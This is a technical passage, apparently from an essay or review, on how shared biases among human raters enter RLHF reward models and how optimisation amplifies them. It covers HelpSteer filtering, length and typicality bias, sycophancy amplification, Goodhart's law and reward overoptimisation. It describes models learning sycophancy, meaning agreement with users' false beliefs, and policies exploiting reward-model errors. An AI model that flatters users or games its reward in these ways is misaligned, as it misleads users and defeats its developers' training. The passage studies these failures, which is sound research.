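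Broukhim and colleagues call this an intraclass correlation, but it differs from the $\rho$ used earlier for correlated errors. Its numerator contains everything that makes the average rating differ between responses, including the shared bias $c(x)$. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the rater terms add 3, for a reliability of 0.25. If all raters then acquire a shared bias with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to quality, reliability rises to 2/5, or 0.4, even though the raters have become less accurate.

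Agreement rates for pairwise comparisons also don't show whether raters are right. Earlier studies that Broukhim and colleagues cite found that two raters chose the same response 73–77% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful and harmless dialogue. If two raters independently pick the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 63% is therefore equally consistent with raters who are right about 75% of the time and raters who are wrong about 75% of the time.

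Agreement also depends on which responses people rate. One person's rating matched the whole panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts when GPT-4o gave the two replies very different scores, but on 49–52% when its scores were close. A dataset full of easy pairs will show high agreement even if its raters are no better than those in other datasets.

### How HelpSteer2 chose its ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratings used in the previous section's comparison of training methods. About 1,000 people in the United States, working through the vendor Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The paper measures agreement between raters with weighted kappa.

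| Attribute | First ratings | After changes to the process | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Part of the rise comes from choosing which ratings to keep. At first, three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and only the three ratings in closest agreement were kept. The vendor also removed annotations by people who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues then dropped about 10% of the prompts because the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. In all, about half of the annotations were excluded from the published dataset.

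Keeping the closest three of five ratings would raise agreement even if the ratings were random. If people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three of any five answers would match, so the three kept would always agree.

Like the agreement filters described earlier, the rule can strengthen a bias. For example, an answer with a well-hidden mistake might get scores of 4, 4 and 1 from the first three raters. Because the scores differ by 3, two more people rate it, and they give 4 and 1. The rule keeps the three 4s and discards the two 1s from the raters who found the mistake. The answer is then recorded with a unanimous 4, although the average of all five scores is 2.8.

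How often this happened is unknown. The vendor also clarified its guidelines and had people review every annotation at least twice, and many of the discarded ratings were presumably careless. But the final kappa of 0.791 covers only the ratings that were kept, so it is weak evidence of how closely two people drawn at random from that workforce would agree.

Coherence has the lowest kappa in the table, but its raters may be no less consistent. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. When responses differ so little, the same amount of disagreement between raters makes up a larger share of the variation in scores, which lowers kappa. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that raters disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness.

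*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 on 40,476 comparisons in a successor dataset. That is very high agreement for judgments of this kind, though a bias shared by most raters could also raise kappa.

### What differences between raters do reveal

Repeated ratings, or many ratings from each person, are good evidence about rater offsets and slopes. Raj found that fitting a separate offset and slope for each of 1,394 PRISM participants reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.58%. The typical error was still 23 points on a 100-point scale. Since only one person rated each reply, the remaining error could come from personal taste, noise or flaws in the reward model that made the predictions.

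Demographics explain little of the difference in how raters use the scale. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency against the fitted offsets and slopes. After correction for the number of tests, the only remaining association was between gender and the offset, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance. A demographically balanced sample would therefore still include lenient and severe raters in every group. These tests cover only how raters use the scale, so demographic groups could still differ in which responses they like.

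Comparing readers with listeners comes closer to exposing a bias that a whole group shares. Broukhim and colleagues found that the two groups preferred the same reply on average for only 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance, although the words were identical and each group's average ratings were fairly reliable.

Some of the disagreement between readers and listeners may be noise. Reliability figures include differences between replies to different prompts, while picking a winner depends only on the two replies to one prompt, which may be nearly equal. Agreement did rise on pairs with a clear winner. But a separate test found that whether raters read or listened changed the gap between two replies by different amounts on different prompts, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and chance would very rarely produce variation that large. Readers seem to share reactions that listeners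 don't have, and vice versa. If quality depends only on the words, at least one group shares errors that can't be detected from agreement within that group.

The same method works for AI raters. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared language models' labels with human labels, including those for YouTube replies. On about 80% of the replies, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Independent mistakes would not produce that pattern, so the models must share some tendency that the human labellers lacked, though the comparison doesn't show whose labels were right.

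### Regressions on features of the response

Another design looks for features that predict high ratings, such as length, tone or agreement with the user. The usual tool is regression, which estimates how much ratings change with a feature. To see what such an estimate contains, let $f(x)$ be the feature and split true quality into the part that the feature contributes and everything else, $r(x)=\theta f(x)+q(x)$. Let the shared bias be $c(x)=\gamma f(x)$. If nothing else in the ratings varies with the feature, a regression of ratings on it converges to

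$$\theta+\gamma+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $\theta$ is how much the feature adds to quality, and $\gamma$ is the undeserved credit raters give it. The last term is omitted-variable bias from other merits that accompany the feature, as when longer answers also contain fewer mistakes. Controlling for those merits can remove the last term but cannot separate $\theta$ from $\gamma$, so the coefficient measures bias only when the feature itself adds nothing to quality.

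The order in which a rater sees two responses doesn't change their quality, but it can affect their scores. Raters recruited through Prolific saw responses in random order and scored the one they saw second an estimated 2.6 points higher out of 100 (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7). Because the order was random, this estimate reflects bias rather than differences in response quality.

In HelpSteer2's preference data, raters favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case better quality would explain some of the difference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference was −0.003 with a standard deviation of 1.95, so position made almost no difference overall. Position bias does little harm to training if the order is random, because it then adds the same constant to every response's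 average rating.

Speed is a harder case. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, and warns that they may mistake a fast reply for a more fluent or reliable one. Speed is not part of the text, so $\theta$ is zero if visitors should judge only the text. But a fast model may also write better or worse answers than a slow one, and the estimated effect of speed in a regression would then include that difference.

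### Length

Researchers measure length more often than any other feature, and the figures vary a lot. The correlation between the number of characters in a response and its helpfulness rating was 0.20 in the original HelpSteer data and 0.08 in HelpSteer2. The correlation between helpfulness and rated verbosity fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the newer raters less. That may be right, but the average response had also tripled in length, from about 500 to 1,500 characters, and extra words probably add less to an answer that is already long. If the real value of length fell while raters gave it the same undeserved credit, the correlation would fall too. Raters could be biased even with a correlation near zero, if they gave credit for padding that made the answers slightly worse.

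Comparing scores for the same replies in text and speech gives some evidence of whether raters value length only for the information it brings. If they do, the length coefficient should be about equal in both formats. Longer replies scored higher in both, but the coefficient was 4.92 points for readers and 3.52 for listeners. Listeners can't skim or see at a glance how long a reply is, so they may rely less on length as a shortcut for judging quality. But they also have to hear every word, so long replies may deserve less credit in speech. The evidence for any difference is weak (p = 0.045).

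### Typical text

People may also prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and estimate it from human ratings. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model, a language model without any training on human preferences, gives to the text. In their model, the reward that human judgments imply for a response $x$ is

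$$r(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(x)+\epsilon$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(x)$ is that probability given the prompt, $\alpha$ is the weight that raters place on typicality, and $\epsilon$ is an error common to all responses to the prompt. The middle term is a shared bias $c(x)$ with an explicit formula.

Zhang and colleagues used the original HelpSteer data, which has 37,120 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*HelpSteer*, 2023). They treated helpfulness as the rater's overall judgment and correctness as true quality. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response was rated more helpful from the difference in average log probability per token. They then fitted it again to all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness.

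| Base model | Pairs | Coefficient $\alpha$ (standard error) | Rise in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 17 points |
| GLM-4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All pairs | 0.46 (0.05) | 28 points |
| GLM-4.5 | All pairs | 0.49 (0.05) | 29 points |

The last column compares a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival with one that is one standard deviation more typical. The values in this column are larger for the full set of pairs, despite the smaller coefficients, because typicality varies about twice as much in that set.

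A coefficient of 0.57 means that if a response's average log probability per token is higher by 1, its odds of winning are higher by a factor of $e^{0.57}$, or about 1.8. The formula above uses the log probability of the whole text, so the coefficient has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the formula. For a response of 200 tokens, this gives about 0.003.

The association is about eight standard errors from zero, so it is clearly real. Whether it is a bias depends on the controls, and the only control is correctness. Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness in these data, which leaves about 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, and an incoherent answer is both harder to predict and worse. Some of the estimated $\alpha$ may therefore come from raters rightly preferring coherent answers. HelpSteer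 includes coherence ratings that could have served as a control.

Length is another possible confounder. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short texts can look improbable simply because they are short. Early tokens are hard to predict because the model has little context, and a short text has few later tokens to lower the average surprise. A one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2 on their measure of surprise without the prompt, while ordinary stories averaged about 2 with it. Including the prompt reduces the problem but may not remove it. Since longer responses in HelpSteer also got higher ratings, some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for length.

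The estimate could also be too low. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, so the same person rated its helpfulness and correctness. If familiar text seems more truthful, typicality also raises the correctness rating, and matching on correctness removes some of the bias the study was meant to measure.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test did not control for quality, and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

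Probability is a poor stand-in for bias because more probable text can be either better or worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, presumably because very probable text is dull and very improbable text is incoherent. They also had seven AI judges choose the better of two short stories. With length held fixed, only one judge clearly preferred the more predictable story. These were small models judging fiction, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate for people, but it does show the value of controlling for length.

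### What reward models learn from preference data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regressed reward models' scores on 19 features of the texts being scored, comparing texts that shared a prompt. The texts came from the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo recorded which features each one had. The study treated helpfulness and harmlessness as targets and the other 17 features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, as "spoilers" that a reward model should not learn.

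The study used two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. Rewards in both spanned about 14 or 15 points.

| Feature | Coefficient without HH-RLHF | Coefficient with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

When the training data included HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with otherwise equal features. Eloquence still added 0.81 points.

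Much of the 0.81 must have come from the other data or the underlying language model rather than from the bias of the people who labelled HH-RLHF, because the model's credit for eloquence was higher before it was trained on any of their choices. Calling eloquence a spoiler is also a decision about what raters should value, and a developer of a writing assistant might well count it as a target.

In 26% of pairs, the second reward model gave the higher score to the response that the human labeller had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labeller on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. Revel and colleagues attribute some of these failures to noisy human labels. The other possibility is that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias that the labellers did not have. Asking new people to label the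 disputed pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If they split evenly or reversed the original labels, noise would be more likely, and if they confirmed the original labels, it would be more likely that the models were wrong.

### Comparisons with an independent check

The clearest evidence of shared bias comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a study that deliberately changed one feature of the answers and then had experts check them. The researchers told language models to write cautiously and uncertainly, assertively and persuasively, in simple language, or in complex language, and also collected answers without these instructions. Raters did not see the instructions. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers marked 300 examples for each type of error.

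Telling a model to sound confident might change how many mistakes it makes, so comparing crowdworkers' error rates alone would not isolate the raters' bias. The figures below are therefore the crowdworkers' error rate minus the experts', in percentage points, excluding answers in which the model refused to respond.

| Type of error | Cautious answers | No instruction | Assertive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
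| Factual error | −5.3 | −16.2 | −22.3 |
| Inconsistency with the request | −7.9 | −10.6 | −16.9 |
| Repetition | −1.6 | −1.8 | −9.3 |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every column, and the shortfall was four times as large for assertive answers as for cautious ones. They also counted more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction, whereas experts counted fewer. This kind of reversal cannot occur in Ji and colleagues' model.

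The exact sizes are uncertain. If the 300 expert examples were spread evenly over the five kinds of instruction, each column has about 60, and the standard error of the experts' rate could be as high as 6.5 points. The 17-point difference between the cautious and assertive columns would then be nearly two standard errors at worst. The experts were also the paper's authors, who concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

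The study also shows that agreement among raters gives little protection against shared errors. Five people each annotated the same 200 pairs of outputs, and their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the paper calls good. But people who overlook the same mistake agree that there is no mistake, so the missed errors raised the figure.

In a separate check, the researchers showed raters responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and asked whether they contained factual errors, regardless of the request. Being off topic doesn't make a statement false, but raters reported more factual errors in these responses. They seem to have let a poor impression of the whole answer affect their judgment of the details.

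Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive people found the answer. This is weaker evidence than the expert comparison, because good answers may also sound more assertive. In a regression of overall scores on the errors that crowdworkers marked, a refusal lowered the score by 0.95 points on a five-point scale and a factual error by only 0.35. The small effect of factual errors partly reflects what raters care about, and probably also the errors they missed, since the regression includes only marked errors.

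On flattery and agreement with the user, *compar:IA* cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023). In that paper's regression on existing preference data, responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. That alone does not establish a bias, because users are often right, and on matters of taste a response that fits their views may serve them better. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Those preferences are errors by any standard that puts accuracy first, because the facts settle which response is better.

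### The missing intraclass correlation

None of these studies measures how strongly raters' errors are correlated, and no intraclass correlation of errors appears to have been published yet for the commercial workforces that rate responses for AI developers. HelpSteer2 used such a workforce, but its kappas measure agreement between ratings, not correlation between errors.

In the Prolific data, a reliability of 0.241 means that true quality and shared bias together account for 24.1% of the variance in ratings. If the two are unrelated, shared bias could account for anywhere from none to all of that 24.1%, so the correlation between two raters' errors lies between 0 and 0.241. At 0.241, any number of raters from that crowd would provide no more information than about four independent raters, while at 0 there would be no such limit.

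Narrowing the range would require gold labels, a record of who gave each rating, and raters from several vendors scoring the same responses. Subtracting the gold label from each rating gives that rater's error, and subtracting each rater's average error corrects for leniency and severity. The covariance between two raters' remaining errors then measures how much bias they share. Suppose these errors have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.3 between raters at the same vendor and 0.2 between raters at different vendors. Then 0.2 of the variance is bias shared across vendors, 0.1 is bias specific to a vendor, and 0.7 is personal taste and noise. Hiring more widely would reduce only the last two parts.

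## What optimisation does with the error that remains

A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and be badly wrong about a few responses. When developers train a policy against it, the policy moves towards responses with high scores. Some of those responses are good, but the reward model overrates others.

Suppose a reward model on a scale of 0 to 100 is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by 50 points. Its average squared error is 0.25, the same as if it scored every response half a point too high. If all the responses are equally good, the half-point error leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the rare error changes it because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the score. The overrated responses rise from 0.01% of the policy's output to 1.5% with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 10, and to 69% with a $\beta$ of 5.

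### From a three-point shift to a different policy

Most shared biases are smaller and more common than that. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* follows one of them through training, starting from the shift described earlier, in which the chance of preferring one response rises from 0.50 to 0.53. If the reward model fits the new probability exactly, the gap between the two rewards grows from zero to

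$$\Delta r=\log\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 0.12$$

This multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. The last column of the table applies to a starting policy that produces both responses equally often.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Favoured response's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
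| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly, and at lower values it exaggerates the split. Developers usually want some exaggeration, since an assistant should give the better answer more often than divided raters choose it. But the formula exaggerates the split in the same way whether or not the reward is deserved.

A reward gap of 0.12 does the most harm when two responses are nearly equal in quality. If the disfavoured response is really better by 0.5, its reward is still higher by 0.38, and the optimal policy still produces it more often.

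The paper hypothesises, but does not test, that working conditions cause such shifts because raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference ranking, and the figures behind the three-point shift are illustrative. One proposed test is whether models validate users more strongly on prompts about distress or loneliness while staying near baseline on neutral ones. A positive result would not prove the hypothesis, because a company might have chosen that style deliberately. The arithmetic applies to any shared bias of this size, whatever its cause.

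### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, has a more developed theory and some direct evidence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over the others, which correct the user. The optimal policy then agrees with the user at the rate

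$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

and the change from the starting policy is

$$p_{\text{new}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. For example, if the reward for every agreeing response is 0.5 higher than for every correction and $\beta$ is 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to 40%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. A biased reward thus adds little sycophancy to a model that has learned the facts and rarely agrees with false claims.

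Under weak optimisation, comparing $m_1$ with $m_0$ amounts to comparing average rewards. Under stronger optimisation, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and 5% earn 3. Corrections earn far more on average, and training with $\beta = 1$ lowers agreement from 20% to 15%. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ instead raises agreement to 42%, because the rare high-scoring flattery dominates $m_1$. A developer who tested only $\beta = 1$ would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

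Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing them, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. Raters can choose agreeing responses most of the time without meeting this condition. Suppose they pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of these pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is excellent. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting responses get the higher average reward.

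The bias could arise because raters like to see a user supported, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second cause is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. This is worth testing because public chatbot comparison sites collect their data this way.

They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for endorsing the mistake.

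They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $N=16$, this makes the top-scoring response about 16 times as probable and almost never keeps a response below the median. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

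The best-of-$N$ result partly follows from the selection method, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. But the gap was measured on a different model's responses, so the test shows that the gap carries over from one model to another. The experiments do not show that raters caused the gap, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could score a fluent endorsement above a correction even if its raters had no such preference.

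### Independent errors and their tails

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it mathematically, researchers write the score as true quality plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$, and ask what happens to $r$ as selection raises $\hat r$. The simplest theory assumes that $e$ is independent of $r$.

The answer then depends on the tails of the two distributions. The chance of exceeding a high value falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

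If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each contributes half of a high score on average. A response that scores 6 points above the mean has an expected quality 3 points above the mean, so stronger selection always increases expected quality.

Now let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance that the error exceeds $t$ points be $0.01/t^2$ for any $t$ above 1. About one response in 740 has a quality above 3, and about one in 900 has an error above 3. Only one in a billion has a quality above 6, but one in 3,600 has an error above 6. Nearly every response that scores above 6 therefore does so because of a large error, and its quality is close to average.

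A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting policy but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score.

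Suppose a policy produces responses that score $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises its average score by about 10 points. If the starting policy scores above $t$ with probability $q$, the new policy's KL divergence from it is roughly $(10/t)\log\big((10/t)/q\big)$.

| Score $t$ | How often the policy produces it | KL cost if $q=t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if $q=e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
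| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points falls almost to zero as the policy aims for rarer and more extreme responses, whereas with a light tail it stays near 10. Since the policy in the heavy-tailed case changes only one response in 100,000, its average quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that optimisation doesn't improve quality. They also point out that other kinds of policy can score highly, and that training may not find this kind.

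Their positive result is that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for the generated texts and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, while the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points on average, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same KL divergence, a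 policy could always produce a response from the top 1 in 600,000.

That is fairly good evidence against extreme scores in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and later models may differ. It is not evidence that shared bias is harmless. If raters add at most 15 points for length, the error has no tail beyond 15 points, but it can still rank padded answers first.

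### When the error depends on quality

Shared bias is most likely to violate the assumption that error is independent of quality. If padding makes answers worse but raters reward it, worse answers will tend to have higher errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that their result is false under the obvious weaker versions of the assumption.

One such weakening requires only that errors average to zero at every level of quality. Let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the reward model's errors on mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all other responses perfectly. Only one response in a billion has a quality above 6, but about one in 800 is a mediocre response that scores above 6 by luck. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the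 selected responses approaches 1 and goes no higher. This happens even though all the distributions are light-tailed. The outcome would be better if the reward model made the same errors on the best responses, because some of them would then get lucky scores too.

A more general treatment comes from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They let quality and error be jointly normal with variances $v_r$ and $v_e$ and covariance $s$. Among responses that score above a high threshold $t$, average quality is then approximately

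$$\frac{v_r+s}{v_r+v_e+2s}\;t$$

They call this case benign. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the selected responses falls towards zero, but their average quality keeps rising. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both distributions are light-tailed.

The conclusion relies on their condition that quality varies more than error, which keeps the numerator positive. Without that condition, the same formula can give the opposite result. If quality has a variance of 1, error a variance of 4, and the covariance is −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25. Responses selected for a score of 4 are then on average 1 point worse than an ordinary response. So a shared bias that varies enough between responses and favours bad ones can make optimisation harmful even without a heavy tail.

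Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the worst responses tend to have the largest errors. Quality is never below zero and averages 1 before selection. In one version, selecting responses that score above 30 leaves an average quality of about 0.001, and stricter selection drives it to zero. Quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this construction only an even worse response can then produce an error of a given size. How the error depends on quality can therefore matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

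### A bound that allows dependence

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes another approach and replaces independence with a minimum correlation between score and true quality. It also replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1, with the average taken over the starting policy. Measure both quantities in standard deviations under the starting policy, and let $\tau$ be their correlation there. If training raises the average score by $\Delta\hat r$, the change in average quality satisfies

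$$\Delta r\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\Delta\hat r-\sqrt{(1-\tau^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The score equals $\tau$ times quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation. Subtracting the largest possible rise in the remainder from the rise in the score leaves $\tau$ times the smallest possible rise in quality.

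Limiting the chi-squared divergence also rules out the low-KL policies in the table above. In the heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that scores 1,000 once in a hundred responses, and about 100 million for the one that occasionally scores a million.

The guarantee is useful only for mild optimisation. Suppose scores are normal, their correlation with quality is 0.8, and a developer keeps the top fifth of responses. The average score rises by 1.40 standard deviations, the chi-squared divergence is 4, and quality must rise by at least 0.25. If the developer keeps the top 1%, the score rises by 2.67, but quality could fall by as much as 4.1 without violating the bound. The bound is very conservative, since quality would rise by 1.12 and 2.13 in the two cases if score and quality were jointly normal. Applying it also requires an estimate of the scores'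 correlation with true quality, not with ratings, because ratings contain the shared bias.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation included an early experiment on overoptimisation. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the overoptimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

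Gao and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in a 2023 paper. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, and the researchers fitted scaling laws to the curves. Rafailov and colleagues later found related overoptimisation in methods such as DPO.

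These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model is right by definition, so shared rater bias is zero. In the summarisation experiment, people judged the final summaries, and any taste they shared with the training raters would have raised both sets of judgments. If a reward model had learned $r(x)+c(x)$ perfectly, people's approval would never fall, even while true quality did. Rising approval is therefore weak evidence that optimisation is safe. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by using factual questions, whose right answers do not depend on what raters like.

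### Does tolerance of label noise settle the matter?

Yudkowsky claims that learning raters' predictable errors would be lethal. One empirical objection is that neural networks can learn the right answer from data in which most labels are wrong, so biased ratings might reduce performance only modestly.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added random labels to the training data for image classifiers. A convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on handwritten digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. Another network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10 random labels for every correct one.

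Random labels are spread evenly over the classes, so the right class still gets slightly more labels than any other. In the digit experiment, the right digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with evenly spread noise and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. At that threshold, which is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for two, the right label is no more common than each wrong one.

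But a shared bias can make the wrong label the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favours particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Beyond that point, a network that learns its data well should learn the wrong answer. Their noise could depend on an image's true class but not on its other features, whereas the credit raters give for length depends on the features of each response.

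Defenders of the objection can answer that an error in 20% of labels is also predictable, yet it hardly lowers accuracy. Much of this robustness probably arises because accuracy counts only a network's top answer. A network that had learned that 20% of ones carry the label 7 would still answer 1, so the test would not reveal what it had learned about the errors. This does not explain all of the results, since accuracy does fall somewhat as noise increases. Some of that fall may come from a shortage of data. Reaching 90% on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

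Reward models are more exposed to shared rater bias than classifiers are, because developers use the score itself, not just the most likely label. Under squared-error fitting, that score rises even if only a minority of raters give credit for length. When two responses are equally good, there is no correct majority to outweigh the bias, so any shared bias makes the undeserved preference the more common one, as in the shift from 0.50 to 0.53.

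OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments are closer to the case in dispute, because they train a strong student model on labels from a weaker model whose mistakes are not random. Stronger students copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes, which favours the optimists. However, students readily copied mistakes that were easy to predict, and the extra credit raters give for length is very easy to predict.

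### Is a small error everywhere harmless?

A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. On this view, a reward model can be slightly inaccurate without doing harm, as long as it is approximately right everywhere.

A simple inequality supports the argument. Suppose the score is never more than $\epsilon$ away from true quality. Let $x^*$ be the best response and $\hat x$ the one with the highest score. Then

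$$r(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat x)-\epsilon\;\ge\;\hat r(x^*)-\epsilon\;\ge\;r(x^*)-2\epsilon$$

Optimisation, however strong, loses at most $2\epsilon$ of quality, and this holds without any assumption about tails or independence. But squared-error fitting controls only the average error over the training data, and the reward model at the start of this section had an error of 50 points despite a tiny average error.

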